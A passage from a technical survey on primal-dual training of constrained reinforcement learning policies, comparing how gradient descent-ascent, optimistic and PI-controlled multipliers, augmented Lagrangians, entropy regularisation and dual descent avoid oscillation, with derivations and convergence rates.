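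Calvo-Fullana and colleagues simulated a primal-dual method on this problem for 400,000 episodes of ten steps. The policy kept switching between always leaving a region and always staying in it, and met the requirements only on average. In one switch, the multiplier crossed 1 after about 382,000 episodes, but the policy did not change until about 390,000, because it first had to unlearn the old behaviour. The researchers therefore train a policy that takes the multipliers as an extra input, and keep updating the multipliers after deployment. The agent still switches behaviour for as long as it runs, and its long-run averages meet the requirements.

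Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the policy and the multiplier can converge together to the right policy and μ = 1, even though the reward approaches the uninformative one at that value of μ. The path that d takes while μ is still changing brings it to 1/2.

### Other updates from the same family

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, show that the circling extends beyond straight-line gradient steps to a broad family of methods called follow-the-regularised-leader. A player using one of these methods totals the payoffs each action would have earned so far and favours the actions with the highest totals, while a regulariser keeps it from switching immediately to the leader. One choice of regulariser gives a form of gradient descent, and another, based on entropy, gives the exponential policy update described in section one.

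The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all of their actions. In continuous time, the limit of very small steps, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the players use different regularisers. Along these trajectories, each player's average regret falls like 1/t, the fastest rate known for such methods when the paper appeared, so low regret does not imply that play settles down.

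The two-state problem satisfies the conditions once μ is capped at 2. The policy then randomizes between two actions, the other player randomizes between μ = 0 and μ = 2, and the game is Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At the equilibrium, each player chooses each option with probability 1/2.

The proof has two parts. First, a cloud of starting points keeps its volume as it moves through the space of accumulated payoffs, so it cannot shrink to a point. Second, there is a quantity that never changes along a trajectory, and it keeps the trajectory from running off to infinity. For the two-state problem, with the exponential update for the policy, the ordinary gradient update for μ and no bound on μ, this quantity is

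−½ log(d(1 − d)) + ½(μ − 1)²

At the saddle point it equals 0.693, its minimum. In a run that starts at d = 0.8 and μ = 1, it stays at 0.916, so the run can never reach the saddle point. Instead, d moves between 0.2 and 0.8, and μ between 0.33 and 1.67.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues also treat games without such an equilibrium. The players then stop using actions that appear in no equilibrium and keep cycling among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is deterministic. This makes part of the earlier argument about extreme limits precise. If the limit in the two-state problem is above 1, the solution is d = 1 with μ = 0, and training settles there. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, even 0.05 or 0.95, the solution is mixed and the dynamics cycle around it.

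In a CMDP with many states, a policy specifies a separate choice for each state, so the problem is not a simple matrix game. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020) extends the recurrence result to games with several decision points, which are closer to a CMDP but not the same.

### Taking turns

Many programs update one side first and then use the new value to update the other. For xy, with the policy moving first, this means

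x_{k+1} = x_k − ηy_k and y_{k+1} = y_k + ηx_{k+1}

This small change stops the spiral because the quantity x² + y² − ηxy now stays constant. By the second update, its new value is x_{k+1}² + y_{k+1}y_k, which equals x_{k+1}² + ηx_{k+1}y_k + y_k². By the first update, x_{k+1} + ηy_k is x_k, so this equals x_{k+1}x_k + y_k², which is the old value x_k² − ηx_k y_k + y_k².

For any η below 2, the points with a given value of this quantity form an ellipse around the saddle point. With η = 0.1 the ellipse is nearly a circle, and the distance from the saddle point varies by only about 5 per cent. In a run that starts at d = 0.6 and μ = 1, d swings between about 0.4 and 0.6 forever and never reaches its bounds. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) proves that runs stay bounded in bilinear games in general, up to a step size that depends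 on the game. It also notes that the alternating update is a symplectic integrator, a type of numerical method that preserves energy and volume.

With alternating steps of a fixed size, the iterates stay bounded, so their average approaches the saddle point at a rate of 1/K, compared with the 1/√K that the general argument gives for simultaneous steps. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) show in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* that each side's regret also stays bounded. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) studies the 1/K rate.

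The last iterate still does not converge under alternating updates, which preserve its initial distance from the solution. A policy that starts far from the solution therefore keeps oscillating as widely as it did at the start.

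## Whether changing only the multiplier's update is enough

An optimistic gradient is twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If both sides use optimistic gradients on the game xy, with small enough steps, they converge to the saddle point. This requires changing the code that trains the policy, which is usually the larger and more carefully tuned part of the program. With a neural network, for example, the agent has to keep a copy of its previous value network, because the old and new value estimates must come from the same batch of experience. The multiplier's update is much easier to change. Its gradient is the measured cost minus the limit, so the program only has to remember one extra number per constraint. Moskovitz and colleagues write that changing only this update would have been the convenient solution, since a standard reinforcement learning algorithm could then train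 the policy, but they proved a lemma that seems to rule it out.

### One optimistic side on the game xy

Lemma 3.2 of *ReLOAD* concerns games that are convex for the minimising side and concave for the maximising side. For at least one such game, it states, no pairing of an optimistic side with an ordinary one converges in the last iterate. The game in the proof is xy. If the multiplier is the optimistic side and both sides move at once, the updates are

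x_{k+1} = x_k − ηy_k and y_{k+1} = y_k + η(2x_k − x_{k−1})

To see whether the pair spirals inwards or outwards, look for solutions that each round multiplies by the same number λ. This number can be complex, in which case its angle gives the rotation per round and its magnitude gives the growth. The updates become (λ − 1)x = −ηy and (λ − 1)y = η(2 − 1/λ)x, and eliminating x and y leaves

λ(λ − 1)² + η²(2λ − 1) = 0

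This multiplies out to the cubic λ³ − 2λ² + (1 + 2η²)λ − η² = 0. Moskovitz and colleagues derive it for an optimistic policy update, but the equation is the same if the multiplier's update is optimistic instead. They state, without showing the working, that two of its roots have magnitude above 1 for every positive η.

Any real root must lie between 0 and 1/2, because elsewhere the two terms of the uncollected equation have the same sign and cannot cancel. The three roots of the cubic add up to 2, but three real roots below 1/2 would add up to less, so there is one real root r and a complex pair. The left side is −η² at λ = 0 and η⁶ at λ = η², so r lies between 0 and η². The product of all three roots is η², so each complex root has squared magnitude η²/r, which is more than 1 because r is less than η².

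It is only slightly more than 1, however. For small η, r is about η² − η⁶, and the distance from the saddle point grows by a fraction of about η⁴/2 per step, compared with η²/2 for plain GDA. With η = 0.1, that is 0.005 per cent per step, or 0.3 per cent per turn around the saddle point. A run that starts at d = 0.6 and μ = 1 takes about 32,000 steps to grow fivefold, compared with 324 for plain GDA. Moskovitz and colleagues plotted such a run and described it as a cycle, and growth this slow could not be distinguished from a cycle by eye.

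### When the sides take turns

The drift is so small because an optimistic multiplier behaves almost like an ordinary multiplier in alternating GDA, where the policy and the multiplier take turns updating. There, the multiplier uses the actual x_{k+1}, and the iterates stay on an ellipse around the solution. With simultaneous updates, the optimistic multiplier instead uses 2x_k − x_{k−1}, which predicts x_{k+1} by assuming that the policy will repeat its last change, so all the benefit of optimism goes to compensating for a one-round delay.

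If the policy moves first and the multiplier is optimistic as well, there is no delay to make good:

x_{k+1} = x_k − ηy_k and y_{k+1} = y_k + η(2x_{k+1} − x_k)

The same search for λ now gives a quadratic instead of a cubic:

λ² − 2(1 − η²)λ + (1 − η²) = 0

For η below 1, its roots are a complex pair whose product is 1 − η², so (x, y) spirals inwards by a factor of √(1 − η²) per step. Substituting the updates into x² + y² − 2ηxy also shows that each round multiplies this quantity by exactly 1 − η². With η = 0.1, the distance from the saddle point falls by about 27 per cent per turn and takes about 460 steps to reach a tenth of its starting value.

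This is the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which Antonin Chambolle and Thomas Pock analysed in *A First-Order Primal-Dual Algorithm for Convex Problems with Applications to Imaging* (2011). They proved that it converges, with small enough steps, when a bilinear term couples the two sides and each side has its own convex constraints. A tabular CMDP written in occupancy measures has this form, but the method would then have to update the occupancy measure directly and project it back onto the polytope of possible measures after each step, which ordinary policy training does not do.

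Lemma 3.2 is correct for simultaneous updates, which the general procedure in *ReLOAD* uses, with each side responding to what the other did up to the previous round. The lemma does not show that a program with one optimistic side must fail, because the two sides can take turns instead. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) point out in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* that taking turns adds almost no computation in a constrained problem. The multiplier's gradient is the constraint value, so a program can measure reward and cost once, update the multiplier, and then use the new multiplier in the policy's gradient.

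### An optimistic multiplier as a controller

With g_k again standing for the excess cost in round k, the optimistic update is

μ_{k+1} = μ_k + ηg_k + η(g_k − g_{k−1})

Add this up from round 0, counting the excess before the start as zero. The differences cancel except for the last, and

μ_{k+1} = μ_0 + η(g_0 + … + g_k) + ηg_k

Engineers call this proportional-integral (PI) control. The integral gain K_I sets how strongly the controller reacts to the accumulated error, and the proportional gain K_P sets how strongly it reacts to the present error. In an optimistic multiplier update both gains equal η, while the ordinary update has K_P = 0. Sohrabi and colleagues note that PI control with unequal gains is a known generalisation of the optimistic gradient method, applied here only to the multiplier.

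The sum is valid only while the multiplier stays positive. Suppose μ = 0, K_I = 0.1 and K_P = 1, and the cost rises from 0.5 below the limit to 0.3 below it. The step-by-step rule changes μ by −0.03 + 0.2, so μ rises to 0.17 and penalizes the policy even though it obeys the limit. A controller that computes the multiplier afresh from the two errors, with an accumulated total of zero, would leave μ at 0. If both gains are 0.1, both versions give 0.

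The unequal gains matter for the lemma too. If the sides move simultaneously, the same calculation as before shows that the pair converges on xy whenever K_P(1 − ηK_P) > K_I. Equal gains narrowly fail this condition. With η = K_I = 0.1, raising K_P from 0.1 to 0.102 is enough to satisfy it.

With alternating updates, any small positive K_P makes the pair converge. While the pair still rotates, the squared distance is multiplied by about 1 − ηK_P each round. The table gives how quickly the distance shrinks in the long run for η = K_I = 0.1.

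| Proportional gain K_P | Shrinkage per round | Does the pair still oscillate? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain update) | none | yes |
| 0.1 (optimistic update) | 0.5% | yes |
| 1 | 5% | yes |
| 1.9 | 10% | no |
| 5 | 2% | no |

The standard optimistic multiplier is therefore a weak choice on this game. Making the proportional gain ten times as large speeds up convergence about tenfold, but increasing it beyond a certain point slows convergence.

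### PID control in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues came to the same kind of update from control theory. Their PID method adds a derivative term, with gain K_D, that responds to the change in cost since the previous round. The multiplier is

μ = max(0, K_P g + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here g is the latest excess, and I is the running total of past excesses, which also cannot fall below zero. The term ∂ is the rise in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. In their algorithm, the agent collects experience, the controller sets the multiplier, and the policy then learns with the new value, so the updates alternate.

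The role of each gain is easiest to see on xy with very small steps, where the two updates merge into one equation for the excess x (with time measured in policy steps):

(1 + K_D)x″ + K_P x′ + K_I x = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, where K_I is the stiffness, K_P is the friction, and K_D adds to the weight. Without friction, the weight oscillates forever, as the ordinary multiplier does. Adding only a derivative term slows the oscillation but doesn't remove it. Stooke and colleagues show that in more general problems, the curvature of the objective and the constraint can also provide some friction, and the proportional term adds to it.

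They tested the method in Safety Gym, the predecessor of the navigation benchmark that Spoor and colleagues used. Randomly placed hazards often lie between the robot and its goal, and touching them incurs a cost. They trained the policy with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm. With the ordinary multiplier update, the cost oscillated or overshot the limit in most environments. In the button-pressing task with the four-legged robot, they set K_I to 0.01 and trained at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding a proportional gain of 1 damped the swings at all four limits and kept the reward high. The plots show individual runs, so averaging over seeds cannot have produced the smooth curves.

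In a second task, where the same robot had to reach a goal with a cost limit of 50, they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude. Raising K_I alone made the swings shorter and smaller until they disappeared, which contradicts the common advice to slow the multiplier down, but the reward also fell. With K_I = 0.1 in the button task, the multiplier jumped between its extremes from one update to the next, and the policy learned less from the reward. Proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 reduced most swings to the level of the noise for K_I above 0.0001, and the reward stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1.

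Stooke and colleagues also added up the violations during training, without letting rounds below the limit offset rounds above it. PI control lowered this total in four environments for every K_I below 0.1, averaged over four runs per setting. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the button task. This is consistent with the spring equation, because an overshoot on the first approach to the limit is a different problem from a persistent cycle.

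These experiments are good evidence that changing only the multiplier's update can remove most of the visible oscillation from a neural policy. They do not measure the distance to a known optimum, and Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of the gains to later work.

### Why momentum makes things worse

Momentum is another cheap change to an update. It adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one and often speeds up ordinary minimisation. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that the two standard forms of momentum, Polyak's and Nesterov's, are special cases of their own controller, a PI controller that can smooth the error in its proportional term. With positive momentum, the matching proportional gain is negative. For Polyak's method with step size α and momentum β,

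K_I = α/(1 − β) and K_P = −αβ/(1 − β)²

At β = 0.9, K_I is 10α and K_P is −90α. The negative K_P acts like negative friction on the spring. It makes the multiplier rise faster when the violation is shrinking and more slowly when it is growing, which is the opposite of damping. A positive K_P, by contrast, can lower the multiplier while the policy is still over the limit. For example, if the excess falls from 0.4 to 0.15, an optimistic update with η = 0.1 lowers the multiplier by 0.01, while the plain update would raise it by 0.015.

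Their experiments come from supervised learning. On a small classification problem that requires every training example to lie at least a set distance from the boundary, their method was the only one tested that found the correct multipliers, and it did so only with a proportional gain of at least 1. In another test, they trained an image classifier that could keep at most 30 per cent of each layer's channels active. With the ordinary multiplier update, the layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below that limit, and test accuracy was 84.1 per cent. With a proportional gain of 8, no layer was more than 1.7 points below the limit or 0.1 above it, and accuracy was 86.2 per cent.

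The result was less clear when they trained a classifier to give positive predictions at equal rates across ten demographic groups. The ordinary multiplier cut the largest violation from 20 per cent to about 1.7 per cent, and PI control did no better on that measure. Without smoothing, the proportional term amplified noise in the measured constraint and made training unstable.

### The same update as an augmented Lagrangian

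The augmented Lagrangian is a much older remedy, dating from 1969. It adds a squared penalty to the Lagrangian. For a constraint that the cost must equal the limit exactly, and a penalty coefficient c, it is

L_c = −v0 + μg + (c/2)g²

The squared term is zero when the constraint holds, so adding it does not change the solution. On the two-state problem, the new objective is xy + (c/2)x², and the squared term adds the upward curvature in x that plain GDA lacks.

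Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that PI control of the multiplier produces the same policies. The reason is visible in the policy's gradient, which is the gradient of the ordinary Lagrangian with μ + cg in place of μ. Call this effective multiplier m. If μ rises by ηg_{k+1} after each policy step, then

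m_{k+1} = m_k + ηg_{k+1} + c(g_{k+1} − g_k)

This is the PI update with K_I = η and K_P = c. The two methods produce the same policy at every step if they start from matching multipliers. This also holds when an optimiser such as Adam trains the policy, because it receives the same gradients under both methods.

With an upper limit instead of an equality, the penalty applies only while μ + cg is positive, so it doesn't push a policy that is already well inside the limit. The two methods then cut off negative values at different points and no longer take identical steps. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that both methods still converge locally to the same solutions, as long as the multiplier of every binding constraint is positive. If K_P is large enough and the step sizes are small enough, these solutions include every local optimum that meets some standard regularity conditions, and from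 a nearby start the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. By the same theorem, oscillation stops above some finite K_P, but a very large K_P makes the problem badly conditioned, meaning some directions converge far more slowly than others. Both effects appear in the table for xy.

The two-state problem satisfies the regularity conditions. The theorem and the calculation on xy describe the same behaviour away from the bounds on d and μ.

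### From xy to a neural policy

A neural network usually fails the condition that the optimum be strict, meaning that every small parameter change that respects the constraint makes the objective worse. For example, the network from section one multiplies its input by two weights in turn. Any two weights with the same product give the same output, so its optima form a curve and none of them is strict. The policy might still converge while the weights drift along such a curve, but neither the theorem nor the xy calculation proves that it does.

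Both results also assume one policy step per multiplier update, but PPO and similar algorithms take many gradient steps on each batch of experience while the multiplier stays fixed. According to Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, the match with the augmented Lagrangian holds only for the first of those steps, and after that the policy minimises the ordinary Lagrangian.

In the extreme case, the two-gait robot from section two always finds a best response to the current multiplier. No rule for choosing μ, including PI control, can then make it settle on the right mixture, because that mixture is never its only best response. PI control works on xy because the policy moves in small steps, so the multiplier reverses the policy's direction before it reaches either extreme. Real training runs fall somewhere between small steps and full best responses, depending on the algorithm and the task.

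Noise in the measured cost is another limit. If the measurement is off by 0.05 in a random direction each round, a proportional gain of 1 moves the multiplier by about 0.05 even when the policy has not changed, while an integral gain of 0.01 moves it by 0.0005. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative terms for this reason, but smoothing brings back some of the delay that the proportional term is meant to correct. Whether the remaining damping is enough has to be tested experimentally, as in the robot tests where Moskovitz and colleagues used a PID agent as a baseline.

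### An augmented Lagrangian method for CMDPs

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly when the policy takes many steps per multiplier update. A full best response is then harmless in the two-state problem, because the squared term makes the correct best response unique. At μ = 1, the ordinary Lagrangian is flat, but the augmented Lagrangian has its only minimum at d = 1/2.

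Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, turn this into an algorithm with a guarantee for the final policy. The multiplier starts at zero. In round t, the algorithm searches for a policy whose augmented Lagrangian is within a tolerance of the best possible value, and this tolerance shrinks like 1/t². The multiplier then moves by half of c times the excess:

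μ_{t+1} = μ_t + (c/2) max(v1 − θ, −μ_t/c)

The maximum prevents the multiplier from losing more than half its value in one round. In the two-state problem with c = 1 and exact searches, the agent takes the rewarded action all the time for three rounds, while μ climbs to 0.75. After that, d is 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and its distance to 1/2 continues to halve. The policies don't oscillate, but every one along the way exceeds the limit.

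The search inside each round is not a standard reinforcement learning problem, because the squared penalty depends on the policy's total cost. The policy's gradient is the one it would get from the reward

r0 − r1 max(0, μ + c(v1 − θ))

and this reward changes whenever v1 does. For tabular policies, Lu and colleagues solve the problem with projected Q-ascent. In each state, this method adds to every action's probability a small multiple of the action's long-run value and then moves the result to the nearest valid set of probabilities. They prove that its error falls in proportion to 1/K after K steps. The objective is not concave in the policy, so the proof goes through occupancy measures, where the penalised problem is concave.

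To get within ε of the best reward and of the limit, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Meeting the tolerance in round t takes about t² inner steps, so the total over all rounds is on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of evaluations needed for the guarantee by 64.

The proof also requires every state to have a positive probability of being the starting state, so the theorem does not apply to a robot that always starts from the same pose. The error bound for the inner search grows with the inverse square of the smallest of these probabilities, which is a factor of a million for 1,000 equally likely states.

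Lu and colleagues extend the result to log-linear policies, in which the logarithm of each action's probability is, up to a constant in each state, a weighted sum of given features. The rate is the same, but the features must be able to represent the required policies almost perfectly. In their later paper on dual descent, they state the condition as an error of at most order ε¹⁶. (The original paper prints 1/ε¹⁶, which would be no restriction.) For ε = 0.1 that is about 10⁻¹⁶, so the guarantee is of little use for policies with ordinary approximation error.

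In Constrained Cliff World, a small tabular problem, Lu and colleagues' method converged to the optimal policy without noticeable oscillation. *ReLOAD*, the method of Moskovitz and colleagues that uses optimistic gradients for both the policy and the multiplier, also converged, after rapid swings at the start. Lu and colleagues tuned every method by grid search and reported the settings that came closest to the optimal reward while nearly meeting the constraint. With log-linear policies and 60 features, their method again reached the optimum and *ReLOAD* did poorly. PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with the ordinary multiplier update and lacks their method's guarantee, performed about as well as theirs. They also ran neural versions on the Safety-Gymnasium robots, which performed comparably to PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation, a method that tries to stay near the limit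 at every update.

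## Proofs for regularised and dual descent methods

Optimistic methods keep the Lagrangian and change the gradient step. Regularised methods keep the plain step and change the Lagrangian, adding a term that supplies the missing curvature. The simplest such term is a squared penalty on the multiplier, with a weight ω:

L_ω = −v0 + μ(v1 − θ) − (ω/2)μ²

The multiplier's update becomes

μ_{k+1} = (1 − ηω)μ_k + η(v1 − θ)

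with the usual cut-off at zero. With the penalty, the multiplier loses a small fraction of its value in every round, so old violations fade.

### A leaking multiplier in the two-state problem

The leak stops the cycling, but it also shrinks the multiplier in every round, so the multiplier can stay at a positive value μ only if the cost exceeds the limit by ωμ each time. In the two-state problem, the policy still stops changing only at μ = 1, so the saddle point moves from d = 0.5 to d = 0.5 + ω. With ω = 0.01, the agent ends up taking the rewarded action 51 per cent of the time, one percentage point more than the limit allows.

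When both sides move at once, each step of GDA multiplies the squared distance from the new saddle point, in the long run, by

1 − ηω + η²

The η² term is the outward drift of plain GDA, and the −ηω term is the effect of the leak. The pair therefore spirals inwards only if η is below ω, and fastest at η = ω/2. For ω = 0.01 and η = 0.005, the factor is 0.999975, and a tenfold reduction in distance takes about 184,000 steps. For ω = 0.1 and η = 0.05, it takes only about 1,800, but the agent then settles at d = 0.6. With η = ω/2, halving the violation quadruples the number of steps.

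Much of the slowness comes from updating the policy and the multiplier simultaneously. If the policy is updated first and the multiplier update uses the new cost, the factor is 1 − ηω, without the η² term, and the step size no longer has to stay below ω. With ω = 0.01 and η = 0.1, a tenfold reduction then takes about 4,600 steps.

A stricter limit removes the remaining violation. With a limit of 0.49 instead of 0.5, the algorithm settles at exactly 0.5. In general, the limit must be tighter by ωμ*, so the designer needs at least a bound on μ*.

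### RPG-PD

A penalty on the multiplier does not make the policy unique. In larger problems several policies can have the same reward and cost, and nothing in L_ω favours one of them. Ding and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, therefore regularise both sides in a method called RPG-PD (regularised policy gradient primal-dual). It adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely:

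L_τ = −v0 + μ(v1 − θ) − τH(π) − (τ/2)μ²

Here H(π) is the policy's discounted entropy, and one weight τ controls both terms. This Lagrangian has exactly one saddle point. If values are scaled so that the time shares add up to one, the entropy bonus is at most τ log A for A actions, so the entropy term lowers the regularised solution's reward by at most that much. With four actions and τ = 0.01, this bound is 0.014.

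In each round, RPG-PD computes the long-run value Q of every action under the reward r0 − μr1 − τ log π. It multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ) and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. This is the exponential update from section one with a pull towards equal probabilities. RPG-PD updates the multiplier μ with the leaking step above, using τ in place of ω. It also keeps every probability above a small floor, because −log π grows without bound as a probability approaches zero.

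The proof follows a distance Φ from the regularised saddle point. It consists of the KL divergence between the solution's policy and the current one, averaged over the states that the solution visits, plus half the squared error of the multiplier. After t rounds,

Φ ≤ e^(−ητt) Φ_1 + Cη/τ

for some constant C. Each step shrinks Φ by a fraction ητ and overshoots by an amount of order η², and the two balance when Φ is of order η/τ. The error in reward and cost is roughly the square root of Φ, so an error of ε requires η/τ to be of order ε². Ding and colleagues choose τ of order ε² and η of order ε⁴. The number of rounds is then about 1/(ητ), or 1/ε⁶, up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.1 that is a million rounds.

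The same rate holds for log-linear policies if the features represent the action values with a squared error of order ε⁸.

### Several constraints and larger policy classes

RPG-PD's theorem covers a single constraint. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, extend it to any number of constraints, for episodes of fixed length. The hard part is showing that a policy close to the regularised saddle point violates each of the original limits only slightly. They do this by letting the multipliers range up to about 1/ε, far above their optimal values. If the policy broke a limit by more than about ε, raising that limit's multiplier would change the Lagrangian by more than an approximate saddle point allows. The wide range also makes the gradients larger, so the step size has to shrink to order ε⁶, and the stated rate is 1/ε¹⁰. Their error bound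 seems to need only about 1/ε⁸ rounds at these settings, up to logarithms. They also use a closed formula in place of the small optimisation problem that RPG-PD solves in every state to enforce its probability floor.

Müller and colleagues then let the agent learn an unknown CMDP and add up its violations without letting safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Over K episodes, the total grows at most like K^0.93. This is the first such bound for a primal-dual method that runs in reasonable time, and it implies that the share of episodes with a violation above any fixed size tends to zero. That could take a long time, since even with all constants set to one, the bound guarantees that no more than 10 per cent of episodes exceed the limit by 0.1 only after about 10²⁸ episodes.

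Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, penalise only the multipliers and allow several constraints and continuous actions. For a given policy, the multiplier that maximises L_ω is the excess cost divided by ω, or zero if there is no excess. Substituting it back leaves an ordinary penalty method:

−v0 + (1/2ω) max(0, v1 − θ)²

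When gradients are exact, Montenegro and colleagues set the multiplier's step size to 1/ω. The old multiplier then cancels out of its own update and the new one is (v1 − θ)/ω, so past violations don't accumulate and drive a cycle. In the two-state problem with ω = 0.01, a policy at d = 0.6 produces a multiplier of 10, and one policy step of size 0.01 moves the policy exactly to d = 0.51. This works poorly with noise, because an error of 0.01 in the measured cost changes the multiplier by 1, which is as large as μ*. With estimated gradients, their theorem uses far smaller steps for both the policy and the multiplier.

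If the algorithm solves the regularised problem to within ε, the violation is provably at most 4ε + ωμ* for a single constraint, so ω has to be of order ε too. The proof assumes gradient domination, meaning that the gradient is large whenever the policy is far from the best response to the current multipliers. Under the weaker form of this assumption, the method needs about 1/ε² steps with exact gradients, or about 1/ε⁶ samples when the gradients are estimated.

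In *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024) return to penalising both the policy and the multiplier, and their method needs about 1/ε⁴ samples for one constraint. The exponent is smaller than RPG-PD's because they take τ of order ε instead of ε² and η of order ε³, so 1/(ητ) is of order 1/ε⁴. If the policy class cannot represent the required values exactly, the error bound stops falling at about the sixth root of the squared representation error. A squared error of one in a million therefore limits the guarantee to about 0.1.

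Their theorem also requires that every small change in the parameters alters the policy noticeably, a condition called Fisher non-degeneracy. The network from section one, which multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, fails this condition because raising one weight and lowering the other can leave the output unchanged. A tabular softmax policy with one parameter per state-action pair also fails it, because adding the same number to all of a state's parameters does not change the policy. Mondal and Aggarwal write that softmax policies meet the condition if their parameters stay in a finite interval, but that can be true only after this redundancy is removed.

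### Dual descent and the corner at μ*

Dual descent solves for the best policy at the current multiplier before every multiplier update. It treats the value of that best response as a function of the multiplier alone:

D(μ) = min over π of L(π, μ)

This dual function is concave however complicated the policies are, and it peaks at μ*. (The papers maximise the Lagrangian over policies, so their D is convex and the multiplier descends it.) In the two-state problem, D is tent-shaped. It rises with slope 1/2 up to μ = 1, where the best response is always to take the rewarded action, and then falls with slope −1/2, where the best response is never to take it. The slope is the excess cost of the best response. It jumps at the peak, which is why the two-gait robot in section two changed gait every round.

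Entropy rounds off the corner. With a bonus of weight τ, the best response in the two-state problem is

d = 1/(1 + e^((μ − 1)/τ))

The minimiser is unique for every μ and passes smoothly through 1/2 at μ = 1. The slope of D is still the excess cost d − 1/2, which now goes to zero at the peak. In general, a function defined as a minimum has a derivative wherever the minimiser is unique, and entropy guarantees this uniqueness. Entropy also removes the scalarisation fallacy, since only one policy is now optimal for the reward at the optimal multiplier.

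The slope can change by up to 1/(4τ) per unit of μ, so a small τ leaves the peak sharp and requires a small multiplier step size β. Near the peak, each round multiplies the gap μ − 1 by 1 − β/(4τ). With β = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, this factor is 0.75 and the method converges quickly. With the same β and τ = 0.01, it is −1.5 and the policy keeps swinging between d ≈ 0.14 and d ≈ 0.86. Entropy regularisation therefore stops the oscillation only if the step size is small enough for the chosen τ.

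*A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2021) proves the general version for tabular softmax policies. The paper shows that the Lagrangian rises at least quadratically as the policy moves away from the best response, which limits how fast the best response can change with the multiplier. It then applies Nesterov's accelerated gradient method to the multipliers, with natural policy gradient steps in an inner loop. Solving the original problem this way takes about 1/ε² policy gradient evaluations.

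With a single constraint, Ying and colleagues can use bisection instead. If the best response breaks the limit, μ is too low; otherwise it is high enough. Twenty halvings of the interval from 0 to 2 locate the multiplier to within two millionths, and the number of steps grows only with log(1/ε). *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence* (Gladin and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to several constraints with a cutting-plane method, which discards a region of possible multipliers after each gradient is computed. According to Lu and colleagues, the cutting-plane method's logarithmic rate holds only when ε is very small.

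### Replacing the inner loop with one policy step

Dual descent with an accurate inner loop is cumbersome because the agent must solve an entire reinforcement learning problem before each small change in μ. In their paper on dual descent, Lu and colleagues show that a fixed number of policy steps, even one, is enough. Their algorithm uses an entropy weight τ, a multiplier penalty ω and a multiplier step size β. For a cap on one cost, the algorithm is as follows.

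1. Starting from the previous policy, take K policy steps on the reward r0 − μr1 with the entropy bonus. At the step size in the theorems, each step evaluates the current policy and then makes every action's probability proportional to exp(Q/τ).
2. Measure the cost of the resulting policy and update the multiplier to (1 − βω)μ + β(v1 − θ), clipped to a finite interval.
3. After T rounds, freeze the multiplier, go back to the initial policy and take a further number of policy steps of order log(1/ε). Return the policy that results.

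These policy steps are much larger than those of GDA. A single step finds the exact best response in the two-gait problem because actions there do not affect later states. When actions do affect later states, one step is not enough, because Q is still calculated as if the old policy chose all later actions.

The proof has to bound how far an imperfect response can shift the multiplier μ. With an entropy weight of τ, an error in μ produces a policy error up to about 1/τ times as large, as the slope in the two-state problem suggests. For a final error of ε, μ must therefore be accurate to about ετ. Suppose the measured cost in each round differs from the cost of the true best response by at most δ. Because the multiplier leaks, old errors fade, and the accumulated errors shift μ by at most about 2δ/ω. With τ and ω both of order ε, δ has to be of order ε³.

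When the multiplier moves by about β, the policy's target moves too, and the logarithms of the target probabilities change by about β/τ. One policy step shrinks the gap to the target by a constant factor, so the gap settles at around β/τ. Setting β/τ equal to ε³ gives β = ε⁴. A leaking multiplier needs about 1/(βω) rounds to converge, which here is 1/ε⁵. This is the paper's first rate for a single policy step per round.

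A sharper argument improves on this. Once the policy is close to its target, a step reduces the gap in proportion to its square, because the values of a nearly optimal policy differ from the optimal ones only by a second-order amount. K steps therefore raise the gap to the power 2^K, and it settles at around (β/τ)^(2^K). The largest β that keeps this below ε³ is ε^(1 + 3/2^K), and the number of rounds becomes

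1/(βω) = 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K)

The table works this out for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Policy steps per round, K | Exponent of 1/ε | Rounds | Policy steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 316,000 | 632,000 |
| 3 | 2.375 | 56,000 | 169,000 |

As K grows, the exponent approaches 2, its value with a full inner loop. The argument works only if the first policy starts close to its target, which takes an initial run of order log(1/ε) steps at the starting multiplier.

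Lu and colleagues extend the result to log-linear policies if the features represent the action values to within order ε⁴. They fit those values on a fixed set of state-action pairs, chosen in advance so that the fit does not depend on which states the current policy visits. With 60 features, the set needs at most 1,830 pairs.

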